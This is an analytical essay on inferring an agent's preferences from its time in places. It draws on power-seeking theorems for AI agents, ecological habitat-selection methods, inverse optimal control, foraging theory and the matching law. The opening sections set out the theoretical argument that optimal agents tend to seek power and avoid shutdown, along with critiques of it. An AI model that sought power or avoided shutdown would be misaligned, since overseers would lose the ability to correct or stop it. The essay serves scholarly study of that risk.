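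Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V\*(s) − r(s) ]

V\*(s) is the highest expected return from s under a given reward function, and the average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. A spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. With γ at 0.9, the spot in the left room where the agent can stay has a power of 0.59, because the agent can collect the other spot's reward only on every second step.

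These figures depend on the distribution of rewards, and a distribution that always puts the reward on shutdown gives shutdown the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore state their theorems for "most" reward functions. They take any reward function and list every version that assigns the same numbers to the states in a different order. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start from, it is true for at least as many versions as the opposite claim is.

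Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate such a vote with the video game Pac-Man. The player's character can be killed by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four. So if the character avoids the ghost, the observer can rule out only two of the six assignments, whereas running into the ghost on purpose would rule out four.

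The theorem about choices applies when an agent faces a fork and two conditions hold. First, the visit distributions available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, once some pairs of states are swapped. Second, the agent can reach the states beyond the fork only by taking one of these two actions or an equivalent one. Then, for every discount factor, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. In the example, going right beats going left in this sense, and both beat shutdown.

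Turner and colleagues need less symmetry for agents that maximise average reward, because only patterns that an agent can keep up forever affect that average. They show that if an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, then for any given one of them, most reward functions lead the agent to settle elsewhere. It may still pass through the given state on the way, unless that state is terminal.

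Reversible moves weaken the link between options and power. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' powers differ by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. On the five-place map with γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, neighbouring places therefore differ in power by at most 0.1. The hallway gets most of its visits because it lies on many routes, and moving there takes away hardly any of the agent's options.

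Agents also don't always head for the state with the most power. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal in two thirds of cases. From the more powerful state, the agent can reach everything it could reach from the other, plus one more thing, but going there is a detour unless it wants that extra thing.

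### Which goals count as typical?

The vote gives every version of a reward function the same weight, but real goals may be distributed quite differently because designers usually try to specify a good reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may still be hard to pick out the versions that don't reward the bad kinds of power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the vote shows little about any particular agent, because an agent pursues its own values and not rearranged versions of them. He gives the example of a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but the man could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely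 to commit a crime.

A participant in the discussion *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* replies that it is often useful to ask what is typical of all the possibilities, even though hardly anything is drawn from them at random. Scrambled eggs could in principle unscramble themselves, but nobody expects them to, since so few of their possible states lead to that. The analogy is weaker than it looks because physicists have good independent evidence for how they weigh the possible states of an egg, whereas there is no comparable evidence for weighing all rearrangements of a goal equally.

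Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Replying that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same means giving up on counting states to predict what the agent will do. The line across room B caused the same problem for the random walker, so both arguments need a reason for dividing the world one way rather than another.

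In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow instead lets an agent care about everything that happens, including how it gets to a place. He assumes that its desires for different possible worlds are independent and symmetric around a common average. In a one-off choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two actions, he finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. In one example, the probabilities of choosing three actions are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. In sequences of choices, he also finds a bias towards having more choices later. These tendencies are much weaker than the theorems about states might suggest.

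By contrast, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. It assumes only that the distribution of goals treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goal except indifference to everything. Under these assumptions, if one option offers every lottery over outcomes that another offers, and some further ones, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first option. But many pairs of options can't be ranked this way, and for those, which option is more likely to be chosen can depend on the distribution.

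Tarsney's proof of this last point uses an example with three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest. An easy-to-please agent values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, so it expects 1 from the first option and 0.8 from the second. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, so it expects 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. Which option is more popular therefore depends on how many agents of each type there are. Tarsney thinks the general argument predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of being able to bring about almost any outcome, since that is attractive under nearly every goal.

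The assumption that agents act optimally matters less. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for any way of making decisions that is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that whenever it picks from the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging its inputs would make it pick from the larger one. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they compare moving down with the four other first moves. For any reward function, an agent that picks the move with the highest immediate reward chooses one of the four under at least four times as many versions of that function as it chooses down. An agent that picks at random chooses one of the four with probability 4/5, so this choice alone can't show whether an agent has a goal.

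In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theorems, calling the account correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Whether the theorems extend to trained agents is separate from what they imply for an observer.

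Most of these objections concern predictions of what an agent will do, and they weaken the warning about hubs less. An observer can doubt that time in the hallway shows a liking for it without believing that all goals are equally likely, as long as several of the goals the agent might plausibly have would take it there. The observer can check this against the map. Suppose that each agent on the five-place map finds a reward in only one place, equally likely to be any of the five, and chooses at random between equally good links. If an agent spends half its time in H, the chance that it wants H is again 29 per cent. If it spends half its time in A, the chance that it wants A is 67 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when every place had a random reward.

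## Does comparing visits with a baseline isolate preference?

An agent that moves at random spends three times as long in the hallway of the five-place map as in any one room. To try to correct for this, an observer can work out how often an agent with no preferences would be in each place, divide the real agent's visits by that baseline, and treat only the excess as a sign of liking. Ecologists have compared animals' habitat use with a baseline in this way for decades.

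The wildlife biologist Douglas Johnson defined much of the field's vocabulary in 1980. *Use* is how much of a habitat or food an animal occupies or consumes in a given period. *Availability* is how much of it the animal has access to, which may be less than the amount that exists. *Selection* is the process of choosing, and ecologists infer it when use is out of proportion to availability. *Preference* is how likely the animal would be to choose something if all the options were equally available. Wild deer don't usually have equal amounts of meadow and forest, so ecologists have to calculate their preference from what they do with unequal amounts.

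The usual tool is a *resource selection function* w, which gives each kind of habitat a positive number. If a(x) is the share of the available land that consists of habitat x, then

share of use of x = w(x) a(x) / Σ w(y) a(y)

where the sum runs over all the habitats. Signer, Scherer and colleagues (2025), in *The 4th Dimension in Animal Movement*, describe the standard way to fit it. The ecologist takes the animal's recorded locations, adds random points from the area the animal could have used, and runs a logistic regression to find out which features of the land distinguish the two sets. The function has the form w = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …), where the x's are features such as elevation or tree cover. A positive coefficient β counts as preference and a negative one as avoidance.

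Raw visit counts would be a worse guide to preference than visits compared with availability. The textbook chapter *Modelling Species-Habitat Associations* describes a hypothetical animal that wants two resources but is never seen anywhere rich in both, because the map has no such places and not because the animal avoids them. Dividing use by availability shows that the animal prefers more of each resource, and gives no estimate for habitats that don't exist.

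*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats the comparison of use with availability as one case of a ratio between two probability distributions, a quantity used in many sciences. The ratio exists only if the baseline gives some probability to everything the agent does. If an observer's floor plan lacks the door between corridor K and room A, the baseline probability for A is zero, so visits to A can't be scored, however many there are.

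### Fifty locations in a meadow and a forest

A simple example shows how much the result depends on the denominator. Suppose an animal has 50 recorded locations, 36 in meadow and 14 in forest. If meadow makes up a share r of the available land, the coefficient for meadow relative to forest is

β = log[ ((1 − r)/r) × (36/14) ]

The animal does exactly the same thing in every row of this table:

| Meadow's share of the land | Odds of use ÷ odds of availability | β for meadow |
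|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.57 | +0.94 |
| 72% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.29 | −1.25 |

So the same 50 locations indicate a preference for meadow, indifference, or avoidance, depending on the baseline. Statistical uncertainty doesn't account for these differences. If the locations are independent and r is known exactly, the 95 per cent margin of error on β is about ±0.62, so both the preference in the first row and the avoidance in the last would be statistically significant.

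The rows may describe different preferences, since an animal that spends only 72 per cent of its time in meadow when 90 per cent of the land is meadow may be going out of its way to find forest. But this reading assumes that an animal with a fixed preference would spend more time in meadow if there were more of it. With w for meadow fixed at 2.57 times that for forest, a rise in r from 50 to 90 per cent should raise the animal's use of meadow from 72 to 96 per cent. If the animal needs a certain number of hours of grazing and then leaves, its use of meadow won't rise in this way.

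Suppose an animal has to graze in meadow for six hours a day and spends the other eighteen in forest. Its β for meadow is +1.10 if meadow covers 10 per cent of the land, zero if it covers 25 per cent, and −1.10 if it covers half. The animal would starve without meadow, yet it appears to avoid it whenever meadow covers more than a quarter of the land. Johnson's definition of preference doesn't help, because the animal appears to avoid meadow even when the two habitats are equally available.

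Ecologists use the term *functional response* for a change in how strongly an animal selects a habitat as that habitat's availability changes. They can estimate it by following animals in landscapes with different amounts of each habitat and letting β vary with r. This distinguishes the animal with a fixed w from the one with a fixed need for grazing, which no amount of data from a single landscape could do. It also improves predictions in new landscapes. But the shape of the resulting curve depends on how quickly the animal meets its needs as well as on what it likes.

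### What could the animal have used?

An ecologist can change r from 90 to 50 per cent by drawing a larger study area that includes more forest, so where to draw the boundary is a substantive question. Jones (2001), in *Habitat Selection Studies in Avian Ecology*, surveyed 185 papers on birds from four North American journals. Among those that tested selection by comparing used with available habitat, fewer than half defined availability in a way relevant to the bird. Many compared nest sites with random sites chosen without regard to territory boundaries, although a bird may be unable to nest in a neighbour's territory however good the trees are.

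The amount of a habitat can also overstate how much of it an animal can use. Great horned owls nest in structures that other species have built. Jones criticises a study that compared their nest sites with random sites but didn't record whether the random sites had an old nest, without which an owl couldn't nest there. A study of merlins, which have the same requirement, did better by comparing their nest sites with unused magpie nests.

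Earlier choices narrow later ones. Johnson distinguished four levels of selection, from a species' geographical range down to individual food items or nest sites. An animal that has settled in a territory has already made a large part of its choice, so comparing its locations with the rest of the territory misses why it settled there. For example, if a bird chose an all-marsh territory in a region with hardly any marsh, this comparison would show no selection for marsh.

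Even a perfect measure of availability doesn't account for transit. *Modelling Species-Habitat Associations* notes that animals often turn up in places that don't suit them because they have to pass through, or because nearby suitable places are full. It calls the common reading of these models' output as habitat suitability "more wishful thinking than truth". Dividing visits by area can't fix this. An animal may often cross a narrow strip of land because its den is at one end and its feeding ground is at the other, and dividing those visits by the strip's small area makes the strip look especially attractive.

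Separating kinds of behaviour helps somewhat. *Puma habitat preferences when moving and feeding* analyses puma movements after removing any two-hour step shorter than 20 metres, to exclude times when the animal was stationary. This keeps a long rest from counting as a series of decisions to go to the same spot. The remaining steps still don't show whether a puma walked through a valley because it likes valleys or to reach something on the far side.

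### One step at a time

Resource selection functions usually assume that the animal could have been anywhere in its home range at any time, as *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* points out. That is reasonable for a fox located once a week and absurd for one located every five minutes. *Step selection functions* instead compare each recorded step with other steps the animal could have taken from the same starting point. The probability of going from x to x′ is

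p(x′|x) = φ(x′|x) w(x′) / Σ φ(y|x) w(y)

Here φ is the *movement kernel*, which describes how the animal would move if it had no habitat preference, and w is again a selection function. For each real step, the ecologist draws random steps from φ (ten in the puma study) and fits w by finding what distinguishes the real steps from the random ones. *Using step selection functions to analyse human mobility using telemetry data* applies the same split between movement and selection to people in a study of the disease leptospirosis.

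*Analyzing animal movement using deep learning* (2026) describes the kernel φ as movement in a homogeneous landscape, but real animals don't live in one. Ecologists originally fitted φ to the animal's observed steps and then estimated w. An animal that stays in a thicket because it likes the thicket takes short steps, so this method attributes part of its preference to limited mobility. Integrated step selection, now the common version, reduces this problem by estimating φ and w together, though the separation still depends on the assumed form of each.

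Estimates of preference also depend on the time between recordings. Over a few minutes, most places an animal could reach are much like the place it is in, so it has little to choose between. Signer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated animals that avoided one habitat and preferred high ground, with the strength of both preferences known. The estimates varied more with how clumped the landscape was than with the recording interval, and in very clumped landscapes they sometimes had the wrong sign.

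The same researchers then analysed location records from eight real wild boar in and around Berlin, thinning them to one location every 1, 6, 12 or 24 hours. Under resource selection, one boar appeared to avoid built-up land at short intervals but prefer it at long ones. It lived in a wood close to both housing and the water where it regularly rested, and Signer and colleagues think the thinned data overrepresented locations near settlements. Two rural boar appeared to avoid built-up land very strongly, which the researchers attribute mostly to an artificial boundary that included towns of little relevance to the boar. Step selection gave more consistent results across the animals.

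Because step selection works locally, its coefficients don't translate directly into long-run use. Dupont, McClintock and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring resource selection and utilization distributions*, connect the two with a *Langevin diffusion*, a model borrowed from physics. The animal has momentum, random jolts push it about, and a steady pull draws it up the slope of a surface whose height is log π. The surface is made from habitat features, with

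π(x) ∝ exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

In the long run, the share of time the animal spends in each place settles at π, regardless of its speed and momentum. The model doesn't need evenly spaced recordings, and Dupont and colleagues extend it to allow for errors in the recorded locations. In their narwhal data, the usual method of smoothing the track before estimating selection pushed the habitat coefficient towards zero, while the single-stage method gave a much stronger effect.

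This model assumes that all places in the study area are equally accessible in the long run and that time spent in a place always reflects how attractive the place is. If narwhals often swam through a strait only to reach a feeding ground beyond it, the model could not represent this reason.

### Where the division is exact

There is a class of decision problems in which comparing an agent's moves with a baseline does recover its preferences. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, introduced it to make planning easier. The baseline is the *passive dynamics* p(x′|x), the probabilities of each next place if the agent exerts no control. The agent can replace them with any probabilities u(x′|x) it likes, as long as it doesn't make an impossible move possible, but it pays for the change. Its cost per step is

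q(x) + Σ u(x′|x) log[ u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ]

The first term is the penalty for being in x, so a low q is like a high reward. The second is the penalty for effort, given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Todorov illustrates this with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the coin is fair unless the agent biases it. Ruling out heads would cost log 2, about 0.69, in effort. The agent does best by reducing the probability of heads to 0.27, for an expected total cost of 0.38, including effort. An observer can recover the cost of heads by dividing each outcome's probability by its baseline of 0.5, which gives 0.54 for heads and 1.46 for tails. The first is 0.37 times the second, and −log 0.37 is 1, the cost of heads.

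With several steps the agent also has to consider where each move leads. Let v(x) be the lowest total cost it can expect from x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the *desirability* of x. Apart from q(x), which it can't change, the agent in x wants to minimise

Σ u(x′|x) ( log[ u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ] + v(x′) ) = Σ u(x′|x) log[ u(x′|x) / ( p(x′|x) z(x′) ) ]

The sum is smallest when u is proportional to p times z, so

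u(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G(x), where G(x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

The minimum is then −log G(x). Adding back q(x) gives v(x) = q(x) − log G(x), or

q(x) = log G(x) − log z(x)

For an agent that never stops and minimises its average cost, the same formula holds, up to a constant shared by every place. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, use these equations in reverse. The observer divides the agent's move probabilities by the baseline to get z, then puts z into the last formula to get q.

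The rule for u has the same form as the step selection function, with the passive dynamics in place of the movement kernel and z in place of w. If animals behave at all like Todorov's agents, a step selection function estimates the desirability of places, which includes the value of whatever lies beyond them. Ecologists who read w as a liking for the habitat itself would then need one more calculation to separate that liking from the value of what lies beyond.

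The five-place map shows the difference. Let the agent also have the option of staying where it is, and let the baseline be an equal chance of every available move, including staying. Every step costs 1 except those in room A, which are free. An agent that minimises its average cost behaves as follows:

| Place | Baseline share of time | Agent's share of time | Agent's share ÷ baseline | z | Recovered cost, relative to A |
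|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.4% | 78.0% | 5.07 | 1 | 0 |
| K | 23.1% | 20.7% | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1 |
| H | 30.8% | 1.1% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B | 15.4% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| C | 15.4% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

From the corridor K, the agent goes to A with probability 0.766, stays with probability 0.195 and goes to H with probability 0.039. Dividing each probability by its baseline of one third gives 2.30, 0.59 and 0.12. If z is 1 for A, it is therefore 0.26 for K and 0.05 for H. The moves from H give z for B and C. For K, G is the average of 1, 0.26 and 0.05, which is 0.44, or 1.71 times its z. For A, G is 0.63 times its z. The natural logarithm of 1.71/0.63 is 1, so the observer correctly concludes that a step in K costs 1 more than a step in A.

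Dividing the agent's share of time in each place by the baseline share doesn't isolate preference. K scores more than twenty times as high as H because it is next to A, although the agent dislikes H and K equally. When every link works in both directions, as here, the ratio of shares is proportional to z(x) times G(x), so it measures how desirable a place and its neighbours are.

However, the shares of time do contain enough information to recover the costs. Dvijotham and Todorov show that the probability of the data under their model depends only on how often the agent arrives in each place and how often it leaves, not on which arrival goes with which departure. In one long record, both counts are the number of visits. So an observer who knows the map and the baseline could fit the model to the agent's shares of time without seeing its individual moves.

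### What makes the answer unique

This is consistent with the earlier result that any value function fits an agent's policy, because Todorov's model fixes the cost of each action in advance and leaves the observer free to choose only the cost of each state. The baseline plays the same role as the price of a new engine in the economists' model of bus repairs, and a wrong baseline causes the same kind of error as a wrong price. If the corridor floor slopes, a passive agent in K might move to A half the time instead of a third, stay in K a quarter of the time and slide to H a quarter of the time. The same behaviour would then imply that A is only 0.67 better than K in value, rather than the 1.37 the observer had calculated.

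The observer also has to assume that the agent trades effort against the cost of places exactly as the formula says, and some agents don't. In the earlier example with two rooms, the agent stays in X with probability 0.9 and in Y with probability 0.5. If the baseline is a coin toss, the agent's moves from X imply that X is nine times as desirable as Y, while its moves from Y imply that the rooms are equally desirable. No costs on the two rooms can explain both. The guard who always walks clockwise is another example. Each step implies that the next room is better than the last, all the way round the ring, which no costs can explain. An observer who knew only how many hours the guard spent in each room would miss this inconsistency.

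Dvijotham and Todorov say that the policy determines the costs and values uniquely, but whether it does also depends on the map. On the original five-place map, where the agent has to move at every step, the policy still doesn't show whether the agent is seeking A or avoiding H. Letting the agent stay put removes this ambiguity.

The method can work reasonably well on agents outside the class. Dvijotham and Todorov tested it on grids with obstacles, where an ordinary optimal agent chose among moves that succeeded nine times in ten, and gave the method the true visitation frequencies. The inferred values were close to the real ones. A controller based on them did 6 per cent worse than the best possible on a small grid and 0.3 per cent worse on a large one. Dvijotham and Todorov don't guarantee similar results elsewhere. They also show that the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues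 applied to taxi drivers is a special case in which the passive dynamics are uniform. That method therefore has a baseline too, though its users never have to state it.

### An unbroken vase

A baseline can make even a single observation informative. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters Alice's room and finds an intact vase in the middle of the floor. The robot has never seen Alice do anything, but if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she has been walking round it.

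The strength of this inference depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose each trip across the room has a 60 per cent chance of breaking the vase if Alice doesn't care about it, and no chance if she does. After one trip, an intact vase is 2.5 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't, and after five trips it is about 98 times as likely. If the vase stands in a corner that nobody walks through, it survives either way, so the robot learns nothing about her preference however long she has lived there.

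Shah and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the observed state, assuming that Alice usually picks better actions. It then searches for the reward function that makes the observed state most probable. This requires a model of the environment's dynamics. A robot that didn't know that dust settles by itself might infer from a dusty vase that Alice likes dust.

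In small simulated rooms, the algorithm learned not to break the vase. It gave no weight to the position of a toy train circling a track, since the train would have been moving whatever Alice wanted. By contrast, a robot designed to keep everything as it found it immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. When the vase was far from any route Alice would sensibly take, the algorithm learned almost nothing about it, and the robot walked over it on the way to its own goal.

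The corridor problem also occurs here. The algorithm gave carpets a small positive reward because the routes to Alice's door usually crossed them. In another room, where Alice had been picking apples, it correctly inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, but it also gave a small reward for carrying them. In a third, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. The algorithm concluded both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, though these motives were hard to distinguish from this evidence.

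Adding up all possible histories is feasible only in very small worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues instead train a model to simulate backwards from the observed state. They compare what the person must have done to produce that state with what someone with the currently inferred reward would do from the same starting point, and adjust the reward until the two agree. In a physics simulator, this sometimes reproduced a skill, such as a cheetah-like robot balancing on its front leg, from one snapshot of positions and velocities.

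Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a state can reflect a lack of time as much as a lack of interest. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, the mess doesn't show how clean he wants it. A better simulation of the room wouldn't help unless it also included the rest of Bob's day.

### The corridor's score

On the original five-place map, an agent that wants only A spends half its time there and half in the corridor, K. An agent that picks moves at random spends 12.5 per cent of its time in A and 25 per cent in K. Dividing the first agent's shares by this baseline gives A a score of 4, K a score of 2 and the other places zero. The correction puts A ahead of K, which the raw shares didn't. But it also makes the agent seem to like the corridor, and clearly prefer it to rooms B and C, when it is indifferent to all three. The other aimless agent, which picks whole paths at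 random, also spends 25 per cent of its time in K, so using that baseline still gives K a score of 2.

Comparing whole routes makes the evidence look stronger, but it doesn't help show which state the agent prefers. A random walker in K has a one in two chance of going to A, and from there it has to come back. Ten round trips in a row are therefore 1,024 times as likely for the agent that wants A as for the random walker. Chen and colleagues describe this compounding as a general property of ratios between sequences. The ratio is very strong evidence that the agent isn't wandering at random, but it applies to the whole route, which contains as many visits to K as to A.

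Comparing single moves with the baseline works better. A has only one exit, so the agent and the random walker both go from there to K with probability 1, and the ratio is 1. The agent's returns to the corridor are therefore no evidence that it likes the corridor. In K the agent always chooses A over H, and that choice carries nearly all the information in the record. An observer who has only the hours spent in each place and divides them by the baseline misses that choice, and still gives the corridor a score of 2.

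## Does a longer stay mean a higher value?

On the five-place map, room A gives the agent the same reward on its hundredth visit as on its first, but water is worth less to an animal that has just drunk. Suppose an antelope needs four litres a day and drinks two litres a minute. It spends two minutes a day drinking and eight hours grazing, although it would die sooner without water than without grass. If the waterhole silts up and yields only a tenth of a litre a minute, the antelope has to drink for forty minutes a day. It needs the same amount of water and the waterhole has got worse, but it spends twenty times as long there. Dividing by availability doesn't correct for this, because the waterhole still covers the same area.

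*Satiation* means that more of something becomes less valuable to an agent as it gets enough. The antelope's time at the waterhole measures how long it takes to drink enough, not how bad it would be to go without water. The antelope's thirst is part of its state, like the commuter's company on the platform, and a log that lists only "waterhole" leaves it out.

### When to leave a patch

The food often runs low before the animal is full. Ecologists call a place with limited food, such as a flower or a berry bush, a *patch*. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out how long a forager should stay in each patch to get the most food per minute in the long run. According to his *marginal value theorem*, it should leave when its rate of gain in the patch falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

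Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, state the theorem formally. Let F(t) be the food a forager gets from t minutes in a patch, and let T be the travel time between patches, which for now are all alike. The long-run average is F(t)/(T + t). As long as the current rate of gain, F′(t), is above this average, staying longer raises the average. Once it is below, staying longer lowers it. The best stay is therefore the one at which

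F′(t) = F(t)/(T + t)

Take a patch with F(t) = t/(t + 1), where the forager gets half the food in the first minute and two thirds by the end of the second. The rate of gain is 1/(t + 1)², so the condition becomes

1/(t + 1)² = t / [ (t + 1)(T + t) ]

Multiplying out gives T + t = t(t + 1), or T = t². The best stay is √T.

| Travel time | Best stay | Food per visit | Share of time in patches | Food per minute |
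|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1/4 | 0.06 |

The patches and the forager's liking for food are the same in every row. Yet someone who judged the patches' appeal by the length of each visit would think it rose as the patches moved apart, and someone who judged it by the total hours spent there would think it fell.

Better food doesn't reliably lengthen the stay either. If every patch has twice as much food, both sides of Charnov's condition double and the best stay doesn't change. Calcagno and colleagues prove this for any gain curve, provided the patches are identical. So a forager with a travel time of four minutes stays for two minutes however good the food is.

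A better patch can call for a longer or shorter stay, depending on how it differs from the others. Suppose the travel time is still 4 minutes and the forager occasionally finds an unusual patch, too rarely to change its average of 1/9 of a unit per minute. If this patch has twice as much food as usual, the forager should stay 3.24 minutes, compared with 2 minutes in an ordinary patch. If it has the usual amount but the forager can gather it four times as fast, so that F(t) = t/(t + 0.25), the best stay is only 1.25 minutes. The forager gets 0.83 units in that time, more than the 0.67 it gets from a full stay in an ordinary patch.

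A patch's value to the forager is the food it gets there minus the food it could have got elsewhere in the same time. This value is 0.44 for an ordinary patch, 0.69 for the fast one and 1.17 for the one with double the food. If the forager had to choose between the fast patch and an ordinary one, it should choose the fast one, even though it would spend less time there. Calcagno and colleagues show that this reversal holds quite generally for gain curves of this shape, provided that the best stay uses up more than half of each patch. They also prove that improving one kind of patch shortens the best stay in every other kind that the forager uses. So a forager may spend less time at one patch only because another has improved.

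### Rats in two arenas

Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, tested the theorem on four rats. Two arenas opened onto a corridor. A dispenser dropped sugar pellets into whichever arena the rat was in, at first about one every 15 seconds and then more and more slowly. When the rat left, doors kept it in the corridor for 5 seconds in some sessions and 30 in others, to simulate travel time. The other arena then opened with its supply restored. The researchers kept the rats slightly hungry and fed them outside the sessions to hold their motivation steady, which removes most of the antelope's problem.

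In the researchers' simulations, the best stay was 89 seconds with the short delay and 147 seconds with the long one. Each visit should therefore be 65 per cent longer with the long delay, but the best share of time inside the arenas falls from 95 to 83 per cent if the delay is the only time spent outside them. The rats stayed longer when the delay was long, but on average they stayed too long in every condition. Their first visits in a session were close to the best length or shorter, and by the end some were nearly twice the best length.

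Animals of many species overstay in this way, possibly to learn how good a patch is. Garcia and Wikenheiser could test this explanation because some arenas had a riskier schedule, which delivered two pellets at a time but half as often. If the rats were staying to learn, they should have stayed longer where the food was less predictable and overstayed less as they gained experience. But they did not overstay less with experience, and they spent less time in the risky arena than in the standard one when the delay was short, and equal time in both when it was long. An observer who inferred the rats' attitude to risk from where they spent their time would therefore conclude that they disliked risk when the delay was short and were indifferent to it when the delay was long, although the food schedules were the same.

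Travel time also affects how long other animals stay. In a field experiment described on the website of the textbook Stewart Calculus, Cibula and Zimmerman (1984) increased the distance between flowers and found that bumblebees spent longer on each one. *Social resource foraging* (2017) found the same tendency in monkeys over 3,187 decisions to leave a patch, but the rank correlation between travel time and length of stay was only 0.069, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The theorem seems to be a good guide to whether stays get longer or shorter, but a poor basis for inferring what one animal values from how long it stays.

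### Sharing time between two sources

When a forager can switch easily between two sources, how it divides its effort may look more like a measure of preference. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), Herrnstein let three hungry pigeons peck at two keys. Each key made food available at irregular intervals, and the next peck on that key collected it. Together the keys offered about 40 deliveries an hour, and Herrnstein varied each key's share. In one arrangement, food became available every 1.8 minutes on average at one key and every 9 minutes at the other, so the first key provided five sixths of the food.

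The birds' share of pecks on a key was close to that key's share of the food, with a largest discrepancy of about 8 per cent. This is the *matching law*. If B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of food deliveries,

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

The result depended on a 1.5-second delay after each switch between keys, during which no peck could produce food. When Herrnstein removed this delay, two birds that were getting about 66 per cent of their food from one key made only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks on it. Presumably they hadn't come to like the richer key any less. Herrnstein thought that moving the keys apart might have the same effect as the delay, and that a longer delay might raise the richer key's share of pecks above its share of food. If so, the split between two sources depends on the delay or distance involved in switching as well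 as on what the sources provide.

Departures from matching are common enough that researchers often use a more flexible version, the *generalised matching law*, which *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* credits to Baum:

B₁/B₂ = b (R₁/R₂)ᵃ

Here b measures bias towards one option regardless of the rewards, and a measures the animal's sensitivity to the ratio of rewards. Both are 1 under exact matching. If the bird that made 56 per cent of its pecks on the richer key had no bias, its a would be about 0.36. The generalised law also fits the foraging of wild pied wagtails, according to *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024).

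A sensitivity below 1, called *undermatching*, doesn't mean that the animal cares little about the reward. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021) found widely varying amounts of undermatching in mice and monkeys. It lists possible causes such as failing to detect the better option, crediting a reward to the wrong choice, and choosing too randomly. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* (2019) studied monkeys whose reward rates kept changing without warning, and argues that a departure from matching under those conditions can come from a good strategy for learning over several timescales.

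On Herrnstein's schedules, an animal that wants as much food as possible has a reason to keep visiting the poorer source, because food that has become available waits until the animal collects it. Suppose a bird pecks once a second, and each second the richer key has a 20 per cent chance of making food available and the poorer key a 5 per cent chance. If the bird has pecked only the richer key for five seconds, there is a 23 per cent chance that food is waiting at the poorer key, compared with 20 per cent at the richer one, so the bird should peck the poorer key next. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* (2015) notes that matching is optimal or nearly so on such schedules, and that these are the tasks where researchers consistently observe it.

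The result is different if rewards do not accumulate while a lever is left alone. Suppose one lever gives a reward on 11 per cent of presses and another on 10 per cent, regardless of how long the agent has waited. An agent that knows these rates and maximises reward will press only the first lever, just as it would if the second never gave a reward. An agent that chooses with some randomness will press both, but the split depends on how random its choices are. If each reward is worth 1, an entropy-regularised agent will press the better lever 73 per cent of the time when λ is 0.01 and 52 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1.

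The matching law is also easier to satisfy here than it sounds. An agent that presses only the worse lever gets all its rewards from that lever, so its shares of presses and rewards match exactly. An observer who took matching as proof that behaviour follows value would conclude from this agent's choice that the worse lever was better.

### When others get there first

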